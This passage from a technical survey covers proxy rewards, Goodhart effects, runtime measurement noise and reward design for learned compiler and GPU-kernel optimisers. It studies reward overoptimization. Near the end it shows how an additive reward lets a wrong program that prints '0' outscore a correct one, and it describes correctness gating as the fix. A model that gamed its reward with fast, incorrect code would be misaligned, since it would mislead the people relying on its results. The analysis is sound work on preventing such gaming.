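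These gains are no larger than the 0.3% to 1.5% that Brevdo and colleagues reported with the simple formula. The applications and compiler versions differ, so the figures don't show which reward trains the better policy. A direct test would train one policy on each reward, with the same programs and the same amount of computation, then time the same applications compiled with each policy. The trace-based method clearly adds a prediction that developers can check against measured speed before training a policy on it for a week.

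### Magellan goes back to measurement

Inlining for speed has been harder than register allocation. In 2021, Trofin and colleagues planned to base its reward on a mixture of dynamic instruction count and an estimate of how much cache the frequently run code would need. But inlining makes profiles less accurate, as Trofin notes in the lecture, so a formula that relies on block frequencies is less reliable. Chen and colleagues said in an October 2025 talk that neural networks were difficult to use here because speed in a datacentre is hard to model. They hoped Magellan would "leapfrog the reward-shaping problem".

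Magellan's language model writes C++ heuristics with the numerical thresholds left open, and an automatic tuner tries different values for them. The system rebuilds the compiler with each new heuristic, scores the results, and gives the scores to the language model for the next attempt. Chen and colleagues say that the loop can use a cost model when measurement takes too many resources, but in their main experiments they measured size and speed directly. They took size from the final linked binary, which avoids the problem of adding up modules, and measured speed by timing clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, as it ran.

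The search for a size heuristic started from one that never inlines. After a day and a half, the best heuristic made an internal search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's inliner did. Across more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for MLGO's neural network. The new heuristic has 143 lines of code, down from 2,115 in the one it replaced. Much of its advantage comes from inlining functions that have only one caller, which lets the compiler delete the original function.

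Improving speed took longer. One language model stopped improving while its heuristic still left clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's did. A newer model, starting from scratch, failed to beat LLVM's heuristic in 100 rounds, which took about a week. Chen and colleagues then started the newer model from the older one's best heuristic, and it eventually produced one that made clang 0.61% faster than LLVM's did.

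Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on another part of register allocation, the order in which values get their registers. On a large search workload, its heuristics improved from 0.55% slower than the hand-written rule to 0.15% slower, ending with one that gives every value the same priority. They count this as matching the hand-written rule, though the new heuristic is simpler, not faster.

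Magellan can measure speed because it needs few measurements. With 40 sets of thresholds per round, 100 rounds produce at most 4,000 candidates in a week, or about one every two and a half minutes. Grossman estimated in 2023 that training a neural network might require millions of calls to a cost model. At Magellan's pace, a million measurements in sequence would take nearly five years.

Some optimisations are hard to evaluate without measuring the program's speed. Propeller, another Google tool, rearranges a finished program's machine code so that pieces that run together sit close together in memory. This hardly changes the instruction count. The program runs faster largely because there are fewer delays in fetching instructions, which block models leave out.

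*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Magellan to improve Propeller's layout rules, and scored each candidate with the processor's performance counters. Each candidate ran ten times on specially configured machines, where repeated runs differed by only 0.02% to 0.04%. The search tried 1,200 candidates in 2.7 days. Its best layout rules made clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method of ordering blocks did. They made no difference to Google Search, but a version tuned separately for Search made it 0.23% faster.

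## What happens when a search pushes hard on an inaccurate proxy?

A correlation describes how well a proxy ranks ordinary candidates, but a search keeps only the candidate with the best score. The more candidates it tries, the more extreme that score becomes. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, but more gradually, by making highly rewarded programs more likely.

### The best of a thousand

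Give each candidate program a proxy score $P$ and a true speed $V$, with higher numbers better for both. Rescale them so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$, which means that both follow bell curves and rise or fall together along a straight line, with some scatter. Then

$$V = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal error, independent of $P$. A search scores $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest $P$. It looks only at $P$, so the winner's $\varepsilon$ still averages zero, and therefore

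$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1, \dots, P_n)]$$

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$ as an approximation of the expected maximum. This is 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.87 for a million. The table applies the approximation to three of the correlations between length and latency from AlphaDev's sorting routines, treating shorter and faster as better.

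| Routine | Correlation | Winner's expected speed, best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 5 | 0.98 | 3.18 | 4.77 |
| VarSort3 | 0.65 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| VarSort5 | −0.68 | −2.20 | −3.31 |

Choosing among the same thousand candidates by perfect timings would give a program with an expected speed 3.24 standard deviations above average. Choosing by length achieves nearly all of that gain for sort 5 and about two-thirds of it for VarSort3. For VarSort5, choosing by length gives a program 2.2 standard deviations slower than average, and a longer search makes the choice worse.

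If $r$ is zero, the search gains nothing however long it runs. LLVM's register allocation score came close to this on random evictions.

The winner also tends to be slower than its score predicts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies learned rewards for language models, gives a formula for a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. On average, the true advantage is the predicted advantage multiplied by $r^2$, the true value's share of the proxy's variance. With $r = 0.65$, a program that a cost model puts 10% ahead of the average candidate should be about 4.2% ahead. A developer can correct the forecast by shrinking every score towards the average, but the ranking stays the same, so the search still picks the same program.

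### Where the assumptions fail

Even if the normal model is exactly right, the correlation is weaker among the candidates with the highest proxy scores, because their scores span a narrower range. The same happens with instruction counts among versions of one program. Within the top 1% by proxy score, a correlation of 0.98 falls to 0.84, and one of 0.65 falls to 0.26. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the correlation approaches zero as the top fraction shrinks, though "extremely slowly".

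This weakening does no harm by itself, and the formula above already allows for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this case benign because the true value keeps rising while the correlation disappears. The result holds even if the error depends on the true value, provided the true value varies more than the error does.

The formula fails if high scores lead to programs of a different kind, for which the proxy no longer works. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart and distinguishes it from regressional Goodhart, where the proxy and the goal are just imperfectly correlated. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because programs with ordinary scores show no sign of the change.

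Tensor compilers, for example, generate programs for the array operations in neural networks, such as matrix multiplication, by choosing a schedule: the order of the loops, the size of the blocks they process, and which parts run in parallel. In *Ansor*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained a cost model on 20,000 complete programs and used it to rank programs with only some of their scheduling decisions made. When few decisions had been made, the model ranked pairs of programs no better than chance. Its accuracy rose quickly as the programs neared completion.

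Some searches build a program one decision at a time and discard the versions that look worst, so they have to score incomplete programs. *ProTuner* (2020) describes how the cost model's errors accumulate in Halide, a compiler for image processing, because the search uses the model at every decision. Ansor avoids this by scoring only complete programs.

### Noise, omissions and exploitable errors

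Random error is the mildest problem. Zheng and colleagues tested Ansor's cost model on 5,000 programs from an earlier search. The model explained 96% of the variation in speed ($R^2$ = 0.958) and ranked 85% of pairs correctly, but its top 30 contained only 62% of the 30 fastest programs. If errors like these are random, they reduce the gain from searching, but searching more still helps on average.

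Independent noise can weaken a correlation but can't make it negative, so if VarSort5's correlation of −0.68 holds beyond the sampled programs, it must have another cause. The likely cause is a factor the proxy omits, since program length doesn't reflect which branches run or how often. A search will readily make an omitted factor worse to improve the score, because the proxy doesn't measure the harm.

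*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which makes random edits to short assembly programs, much as AlphaDev-S does. Its speed score adds up the typical latencies of all the instructions, as if they ran one after another. The total correlated well with measured runtime, except for programs that ran an unusually large or small share of their instructions in parallel. Splitting Kennelly's checksum routine into three streams makes it faster but worsens its score, because the split adds four instructions.

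Developers can sometimes add the missing cost. *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) combines STOKE's total with a second total that covers only the instructions executed on test inputs. The second total is a better guide for programs with loops. But current cost models still omit some costs. *Tensor Seeks Layout* (2026) describes a compiler that chooses how to arrange each array in memory. Given two choices, its cost model correctly predicts which is faster, or that they tie, about 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The model includes the cost of rearranging an array, but not the effect of the new arrangement on later memory accesses.

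A proxy can also be accurate for almost every program and badly wrong for a few, and a search is good at finding those few. Say a cost model greatly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A test on 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A search through 10,000 candidates will find about ten overrated programs and rank them all above the program that is actually fastest.

*A Deep Learning Based Cost Model for Automatic Code Optimization* (2021) reports that mispredictions by Halide's cost model led the compiler to choose transformations that made programs slower.

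STOKE's correctness score, which counts the wrong bits in a program's output, had a similar weakness. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two, which in binary has a single 1. A program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test, so it scores very well despite being useless. STOKE couldn't build a correct program from scratch for this task, or for two others with similar near misses. STOKE doesn't return such programs, because a theorem prover checks any candidate that passes all the tests.

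Plotting true speed against proxy score as the search proceeds helps to tell these problems apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if independent, normally distributed noise is the only problem, the true value must keep rising with the proxy, just more slowly. If measured speed starts to fall while the score is still improving, the proxy has some other fault.

### Rank by proxy, then time the best

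The usual remedy is to shortlist programs with the proxy and then time them. Schkufza and colleagues considered timing every candidate, but compiling each one and running it often enough for a stable result was far too slow for the inner loop of their search. STOKE therefore uses its latency total to guide the search, then times every program whose final score is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest. In a routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, STOKE replaced four multiplications with one wider multiplication. The resulting code was 16 lines shorter than GCC's at `-O3` and 1.6 times as fast.

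A shortlist helps only if it contains a fast program. The three-stream checksum would probably make STOKE's shortlist, since four low-latency instructions add little to the total. But if the proxy is wrong about a whole class of programs, all of them may be left off the shortlist and never timed.

Tensor compilers reduce this risk by using the timings to correct the model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, introduced AutoTVM, which repeats three steps:

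1. It runs 128 searches in parallel, each up to 500 steps long, guided by the cost model's predictions.
2. It picks 64 candidates to time. Most have good predictions and differ from one another, and about 5% are random.
3. It times them, adds the results to its data and refits the model.

Each round can use up to 64,000 predictions but needs only 64 timings. If the model overrates a certain kind of program, some of those programs will reach the shortlist and run slowly, and the refitted model should rank that kind lower. The random picks provide some data on programs that the model wrongly ranks low.

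AutoTVM found GPU programs twice as fast as those from random search. Whole neural networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as in existing frameworks, partly because AutoTVM could also merge operations. Training the model to rank programs usually worked slightly better than training it to predict their running times. Estimates of the model's uncertainty did not improve the search.

Ansor uses the same loop, comparing tens of thousands of programs in seconds and timing at most 1,000 for each test case. It fits its model most closely to the fast programs by weighting each error in proportion to the program's speed. Ansor matched AutoTVM's result on the image classifier ResNet-50 with 6,403 timings, compared with AutoTVM's 21,220. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the search itself, a larger set of possible programs and better allocation of timings.

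If a developer can't collect new timings, they can make the model's predictions pessimistic instead. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) searches for inputs that the model scores highly, then trains the model to score them lower. *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) applies this idea to chip design, where a learned model's overestimates had misled the optimiser.

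### Newer cost models under search

Recent work increasingly judges cost models by the programs they help find. *TCL* (2026) scores a model by the speed of the programs it ranks highest, on the grounds that average error and pairwise accuracy are weaker measures of how well it identifies fast programs.

In *Toward Compiler World Models*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a new cost model into Ansor's search. Their model predicts how each scheduling step changes the program, whereas most others use only the finished code, where superficial differences can distort their predictions. For example, a loop of 1,024 iterations splits evenly into blocks of 16, but a loop of 1,023 needs extra code for the remainder, so the two programs look quite different even though they perform almost identically.

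On 22 GPU tasks, the new model's programs were 2.14 times as fast as Ansor's when each search could time 16 candidates, 1.37 times as fast with 64 timings and 1.09 times as fast with 1,024. On a CPU, they were 1.54 times as fast with 64 timings and 1.01 times as fast with 1,024. A better proxy therefore matters most when timings are scarce. With 1,024 timings on the GPU, the new model came within 2.2% of Ansor's performance with 10,240.

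Language models can also act as cost models. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, used them to predict how much faster each of 480 GPU kernels would run than a reference version. Timing only the 5% that one small model ranked highest recovered 77% of the best available speedup, and timing half recovered 94%. But that model underestimated the speedup of kernels that ran more than four times as fast as the reference, which are the most important ones to find in a search.

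A real search then used a trained version of this model. It generated four times as many kernels as the baseline and timed only the quarter that the model ranked highest, so both searches timed the same number. The search with the model found a faster kernel on three of six tasks and tied on one. On the other two, its best kernels were about 5% and 7% behind, but both searches had nearly reached their best results early, so extra candidates could add little.

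How a compiler chooses which programs to time also affects what it finds. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (2026) ranks each candidate by the time it could achieve with its best schedule, assuming that either computation or memory traffic limits its speed. With an optimistic estimate like this, the compiler may time programs that turn out slower than estimated, but it is less likely to discard a good program because its initial schedule is poor.

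### When a rough proxy is the better choice

A search can evaluate far more candidates in the same time if its proxy is quick to compute. At CompilerGym's average speeds, an agent can compute about 1,500 IR instruction counts in the time it takes to measure one runtime. The table shows how accurate the count must be to do as well as timing, under the normal model and assuming exact timings.

| Timings the budget allows | Counts the budget allows | Correlation at which they tie |
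|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.66 |

When there is time for only ten measurements, searching with even a poor proxy can give better results than measuring candidates directly. As the budget grows, extra candidates improve the best score less and less, so the proxy has to be more accurate to match direct measurement.

Combining the two can beat either one alone. Suppose a search has time for 1,000 measurements and spends half of it on 750,000 instruction counts and the other half on timing the best 500 programs. These are the winner's expected speeds, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

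| Correlation | Counts only | Timings only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.85 | 3.24 | 4.81 |
| 0.65 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 4.6 |
| −0.68 | −3.36 | 3.24 | −0.1 |

At 0.65, the proxy is accurate enough to produce a strong shortlist but not to identify the fastest program, so timing the shortlisted programs helps a lot. At −0.68, the shortlist is so poor that even the fastest program on it is about average.

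These figures probably overstate the proxy's usefulness, because they assume that the correlation holds for one-in-a-million programs and that generating a candidate takes no time. Khan and colleagues say that testing GPU kernels can take ten times as long as generating them, a much smaller ratio than 1,500.

Still, experiments with real compilers support the general point. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) reports that when access to Google's AI chips was limited, searches that used a learned cost model found faster programs than searches that relied on the hardware alone. *A Deep Learning Based Cost Model for Automatic Code Optimization* compares a search that relies entirely on predictions with one that runs every candidate. The prediction-based search was quicker and gave competitive results on most benchmarks, but it missed the best transformations for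 `heat2d`, `jacobi2d` and `seidel2d`.

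## How noisy is measured runtime?

The same program on the same machine takes a slightly different time on every run. This random error averages out over enough runs. Timings can also be biased by a fixed detail of the setup, such as where the program sits in memory. Bias shifts every run in the same direction, so repetition can't remove it.

### Random variation

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes random variation to operating system scheduling, cache state and background programs. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of their code, adds changes in clock frequency, throttling when the processor gets hot, and slow drift of the whole machine.

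Runtime noise depends on the program and the machine. The runtimes of the Python programs that Peng and colleagues timed varied by about 2% to 6%. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up scientific software, includes a check that measures the speedup of 32 unmodified programs over themselves. Twenty-seven of the measured speedups were within 2% of 1, but the lowest was 0.92.

Suppose that a program's time varies by 5% from run to run (one standard deviation), and that a developer times two programs $n$ times each. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

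$$5\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A 1% difference equals two standard errors when $n = 200$, which means 400 runs in total. With that many runs, a true difference of 1% would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 1% as above it. Passing the test 80% of the time takes about 400 runs of each program. A 0.5% difference requires four times as many runs in each case.

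### Why the fastest timing is often a lucky one

Noise is more harmful when an optimiser picks the fastest of many programs. If it times 100 identical programs once each, and the timings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the shortest will on average be 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. That program will look about 12.5% faster than average only because it happened to run when the machine was less busy.

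Real candidates do differ, but often by less than the noise. Suppose their true speeds have a standard deviation of 2%, the noise is still 5%, and the optimiser has time for 2,500 timings. The previous section's formula for the winner's expected speed then gives these results, relative to the average candidate:

| Programs | Timings of each | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage |
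|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 25 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 100 | 4.1% | 3.8% |

Compared with timing each program several times, timing each one only once makes the search select a slower program whose measured runtime looks faster. Timing the winner again would give an unbiased estimate of its speed, but it wouldn't recover the better programs that the search had already rejected. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since a program whose measured runtime is low by chance earns a high reward, which makes the policy more likely to generate it again.

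Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, found much larger errors when they tested a timing tool called Hyperfine on 500 pairs of identical programs. Every speedup should have been 1, but the average was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. They were building PIE, a collection of edits that made C++ programs faster, and counted an edit as an improvement if it saved more than 10% of the running time. Timings like these would have added many edits that did nothing to the collection. The older data set they took the programs from also has unreliable timings, which imply a speedup of 2.44 between two identical submissions.

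Part of the 1.12 probably comes from averaging raw speedups instead of their logarithms, since speedups of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25.

### Bias from memory layout

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) wrote a tiny program that adds to three variables 65,536 times. They then lengthened an environment variable, a text setting that the operating system passes to every program. The program never used this variable, but its running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

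Unix places these settings in memory ahead of the program's stack, which holds its local variables. A longer setting moves the stack, which changes how the variables line up with the processor's internal structures.

The same thing happened with real programs. Mytkowicz and colleagues asked whether GCC's `-O3` setting produces faster code than `-O2` on 12 programs from a standard benchmark suite. They varied the size of the environment and the link order, which is the order in which the build joins the compiled files into one program. These are some of the widest ranges they found for the speedup of `-O3` over `-O2`:

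| Program | What they varied | Lowest speedup | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| `perlbench` | Link order | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| `perlbench` | Environment size | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| `lbm` | Environment size | 0.88 | 1.09 |

Each speedup came from five runs at each setting, and the error margins were narrow. A developer would have consistently found that `-O3` made `lbm` 12% slower in one environment and 9% faster in another.

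Most programs varied less. For link order, the median range was 2% on one processor and 8% on an older one. These ranges are still as large as many of the gains reported for learned optimisers. The best link order for `perlbench` on one processor was not the best on the other. Averaging over all 12 programs didn't cancel the bias, because the average speedup still varied by 7% across 66 setups.

Their remedy is to vary the setup deliberately and average the results. They measured `perlbench` in 484 setups, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and estimated the speedup from `-O3` at 1.007 ± 0.003. The average gain was under 1%, but a single setup could have shown anything from an 8% loss to a 10% gain.

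Curtsinger and Berger (2013) point out that a compiled program is only one sample of the possible memory layouts, however many times it runs. Their tool, STABILIZER, automatically moves the program's functions and stack to new random places every half second, so a one-minute run averages over about 120 layouts. It also randomises where new data goes in memory. The median program ran 6.7% slower with the tool, but the slowdown applies to both versions being compared.

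Curtsinger and Berger used Stabilizer to compare LLVM's `-O3` with `-O2` on 18 programs. Nine programs changed speed significantly under `-O3`, of which six became faster and three slower. Across the whole suite, `-O3` had no significant effect (p = 0.264), and they describe its effect as indistinguishable from random noise. That description fits the suite as a whole, but a policy that chooses settings for each program could still gain from using `-O3` on the six that it helped.

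Layout is a particular problem for learned optimisers because almost any edit to a program changes its layout. Suppose each new version gets a layout that shifts its time by 2% (one standard deviation), on top of the 5% random variation. This adds an error of about 2.8% to the difference between two versions, and running each version more times doesn't reduce it. If every run instead gets a fresh layout, the error averages out along with the noise, and about 232 runs of each version give the precision that 200 runs would give without any layout effect.

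A program with a lucky memory layout does run faster on that machine, so in that sense the timing is correct. But the next edit may change the layout again, and the optimiser will have learned nothing that helps with other programs.

### Timing on a simulated processor

Shypula and colleagues avoided noisy hardware by measuring PIE's programs on gem5, a detailed software model of a processor, set up to resemble an Intel Skylake. A program that always does the same work gets the same time on every simulated run. Simulation also lets researchers optimise for processors they don't own. *ECO* (2025), a later project on code optimisation, also uses gem5, choosing it over Hyperfine because gem5 is more consistent, though it needs more computation.

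Simulating a program takes far more computation than running it directly. *Toward Reproducible and Standardized Computer Architecture Simulation with gem5* (2025) lists a small benchmark that runs for 0.09 seconds on a simulated Arm processor and takes 927 seconds to simulate, about 10,000 times as long. A larger version, with 351 seconds of simulated running time, took the equivalent of 34 days. Shypula and colleagues needed over 42.8 million simulations, so they limited each one to two minutes and dropped test cases that took longer. At the speeds of the two Arm runs, two minutes of simulation covers about 12 to 14 milliseconds of running time.

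Simulated times can also be wrong. According to *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024), simulators like gem5 are useful for comparing processor designs but "not particularly accurate" at predicting how long code takes on real hardware. One reason is that a new processor is so hard to model in detail that researchers often use a model of a different processor instead. Another is that manufacturers don't publish all the details of their designs. Faster simulators add further errors. *Scaling Architectural Simulation to Giga Instructions Per Second* (2026) describes one whose cycle counts differed from gem5's by 5% to 6% on average for single-core processors.

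Simulation does not remove layout bias either. When Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated their link-order experiment on m5, a forerunner of gem5, the speedup from `-O3` for one program ranged from 0.8 to 1.1. They traced this to whether an important loop fitted into a single cache line, the block in which a cache stores memory. A deterministic simulator produces the same biased result every time, which can make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

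### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Removes | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average of more runs | Random variation | Four times the runs to halve the error |
| Median | The influence of a few very slow runs | About 57% more runs than an average needs, if the noise is normal |
| Minimum or low percentile | Disturbances that only slow a program down | Ignores slow runs that the program itself causes |
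| Warm-up runs | Start-up effects, such as empty caches | Hides a cost that users may pay |
| Interleaved runs | Slow drift in the machine's speed | Very little, but sudden disturbances remain |
| Isolated machine | Competition from other programs | Hardware sits idle between timings |
| Longer-running tests | Fixed overheads and short interruptions | Fewer candidates per hour |
| Random layouts | Layout bias | Many builds, or a tool that slows the program |
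| Simulation | Random variation | Thousands of times slower, and not the real processor |

The average, median and minimum runtime can differ considerably for the same program. If nine runs take 100 milliseconds and an interruption stretches the tenth to 300, the average is 120 while the median and minimum are both 100. AlphaDev's fifth percentile, taken over 100 machines in the final comparisons, works much like a minimum. Both can miss occasional slow runs that users will notice, such as those caused by the program pausing to free memory.

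The minimum measured runtime also falls as the number of runs grows. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, the fastest of 10 runs is about 7.7% below the average, and the fastest of 100 is about 12.5% below. A program that gets more runs will therefore look faster, so a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each program.

Interleaving means running the programs in turn: A, B, A, B. If the machine heats up and slows down by 2% halfway through the test, and all the runs of A come first, B will look 2% slower. If the runs alternate, the slowdown affects both programs about equally. Interleaving takes almost no extra effort.

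Longer tests reduce relative noise because many disturbances have a fixed size. Chambon and colleagues note that delays in starting and scheduling a program can add tens of milliseconds to a timing. A 20-millisecond delay is 40% of a 50-millisecond test but 0.4% of a five-second one. *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes Nanobench, a timing library that handles short programs by choosing the number of runs based on the program's running time and how much that time varies.

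The test inputs may matter more than the number of runs. Le and colleagues took 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of Python speed, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. When the researchers ran both solutions 30 times, only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster than the standard ones.

They then examined 308 of the others by hand. In 99, the "faster" solution made no meaningful change, such as one that only reordered some conditions. The other 209 had plausible improvements that the tests were too small to reveal. With more demanding tests written by language models, about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retested showed a significant gain. A reward based on the original tests would have been mostly noise, even for solutions with a better algorithm.

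### Timing kernels on a shared GPU

GPU kernels can finish in microseconds, and agents that write them may time hundreds of versions. Developers usually run a kernel a few times to warm up, then time it repeatedly, often clearing the GPU's cache between runs, and take a summary such as the median. They also reserve a whole GPU for each agent or benchmarking command so that other work doesn't disturb the timings.

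*KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this reserved time is wasted. In a typical workload, the median benchmarking command took 2.6 seconds. Starting up and compiling the kernel took 81% of that time, and checking its output took 10%. The timed loop, the only part that needs the hardware to itself, took 0.22 seconds, or 8.5%.

Sharing a GPU distorts runtime measurements. When eight commands ran at once on each GPU, measured kernel times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when each command ran alone. Sharing also changed which kernel looked fastest. One agent had written two kernels that took 49.0 and 50.3 microseconds. When 64 agents shared the hardware, the measurements were 53.9 and 49.3, so the agent would have kept the slower kernel. Six of the ten pairwise rankings among its candidates reversed. Repeating the timings doesn't fix this, because the other work slows most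 of the repeats too.

KREX lets commands share a GPU except while one of them is timing a kernel. The developer or agent marks the timed code, and the system then takes these steps:

1. It blocks new GPU work from the other commands.
2. It waits for their unfinished GPU work to complete.
3. It freezes their processes on the CPU, which could otherwise delay the kernel's launch.
4. It clears the GPU's cache and runs the timed code.
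5. It unfreezes the other commands and lets them use the GPU again.

On Nvidia GPUs, this completed 3.4 times as many commands per minute as reserving the GPU for each command. Feng and colleagues judge accuracy by the 95th percentile of the timing error, so 95% of timings exceed the original by no more than that amount. For kernels longer than a millisecond, this error was 2.5% with KREX and 154% with unprotected sharing. Timing each command alone on the GPU a second time gave an error of 0.9% relative to the first set of timings.

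Timings of very short kernels are noisy even when the GPU is running nothing else. For kernels that run in under 0.1 milliseconds, the same error between two sets of undisturbed timings was 12.1% on Nvidia GPUs and 7.6% on AMD GPUs. An agent choosing between two such kernels whose measured runtimes differ by a few per cent may therefore be choosing largely by luck.

Long runs can also make a timing method less reliable than it was in its original tests. KernelBench, a widely used set of GPU programming tasks, averages its timings on the grounds that they vary by less than 3%. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, 2026) had agents refine each kernel 50 times on a dedicated GPU and found that the variation did not consistently stay below 3%. They switched to the median to limit the effect of brief delays from the operating system and the GPU's driver. The median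 suits a dedicated GPU, where these delays are occasional, but on a busy shared GPU they are frequent enough to raise the median too.

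## How can measured runtime be turned into a reward that trains?

A developer has to decide how to convert a measured runtime into a reward. Most of the systems in this section train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 16, and the algorithm calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that solution's reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

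### Five ways to score the same times

Suppose a model writes five correct solutions to a problem, and the reference solution takes 10 seconds. The table shows five ways to score them. The log speedup uses base 2 and is limited to between −0.5 and 4. The figures for human solutions are made up.

| Running time | Minus the time in seconds | Speedup | Clipped log speedup | Human solutions beaten | Meets a 2-second limit |
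|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | −20 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10% | 0 |
| 10 s | −10 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 5 s | −5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 s | −1 | 10 | 3.3 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.1 s | −0.1 | 100 | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| **Average** | −7.2 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 60% | 0.4 |

With raw time, the 0.1-second solution earns hardly more than the 1-second one, although it is ten times as fast. Plain speedup gives too much weight to extreme results. The 1-second solution is ten times as fast as the reference and earns a reward of 10, but a single extreme result raises the group's average to 22.7, so training would make this very good solution less likely. With the clipped logarithm, the 1-second solution's reward is comfortably above average.

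A rank or a time limit also removes extreme values, but each needs extra information. Ranking requires a collection of human solutions, timed under the same conditions. A time limit has to suit the problem, because if every solution meets it, or none does, they all get the same reward and there is no training signal.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, compared two rewards, plain speedup and a score with four fixed levels. Their agent rewrites neural-network operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as GPU kernels. During training, it has up to 150 turns to compile, test and time its work. Under the second reward, an incorrect kernel earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. A correct kernel earns 2 if it takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it beats both ordinary PyTorch and the library's own compiler, `torch.compile`, by that margin.

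| Reward | Correct | Faster than `torch.compile` | Average speedup over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Fixed steps | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

These results cover the 250 tasks in KernelBench. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, which vary greatly in how much they can be sped up. When the reward is plain speedup, improving an easy kernel from 10 to 11 times the baseline's speed adds 1 to the reward, while improving a hard one from 0.9 to 1.1 times adds only 0.2. With fixed steps, only the hard kernel moves up a step. The 5% margin also stops some kernels from earning a higher reward through timing noise alone.

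The average speedup reached 2.11, which is a little surprising given that the reward stops rising at about 5%. The speedup is probably this large because techniques that reliably beat a compiler, such as merging operations into one kernel to avoid trips to memory, usually save far more than 5%. The evaluation also counts the fastest kernel from each attempt.

Plain speedup can still work as a reward. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a model trained to rewrite a compiler's assembly output, with a reward based on correctness and speedup. Training raised the share of correct programs from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. Compiled code leaves less room for improvement than an unoptimised program, so extreme speedups are probably rarer and distort the reward less.

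*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) uses the clipped logarithm from the table. Speedups beyond 16 get no extra reward, and a kernel whose running time varies a lot between runs loses some reward. The paper also adds a score that needs no timing. It comes from a small neural network trained on pairs of fast and slow kernels to rate features of the code, such as how it accesses memory and how many threads it uses.

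On KernelBench, training with both parts gave 93% correct kernels and an average speedup of 6.41. The execution-based part alone gave 84% and 4.3, and the structural score alone gave 76% and 3.7. Adding the structural score, a proxy that takes little compute, therefore improved results even though the reward already included measured runtime. The experiment does not show how much the logarithm helped, because no version used plain speedup.

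### When should speed count?

The obvious way to combine correctness and speed is to add them. Say correctness is worth 0.4 and speed is worth up to 0.6, in proportion to the share of human solutions the program beats:

- A program that immediately prints "0" is wrong but beats every human solution on time. It earns 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.
- A correct program that beats 20% of human solutions earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

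The useless program gets the higher reward. This happens whenever the difference in the speed term is larger than the difference in the correctness term. Giving correctness more weight fixes the order of these two programs, but on a hard problem all 16 solutions may be wrong. An additive reward still ranks them by speed, so the model learns to write incorrect programs that run faster.

The usual remedy is a gate under which speed earns nothing unless the program is correct. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) applies this gate within a weighted sum of format, correctness and efficiency scores, setting the efficiency score to zero if the code fails its tests.

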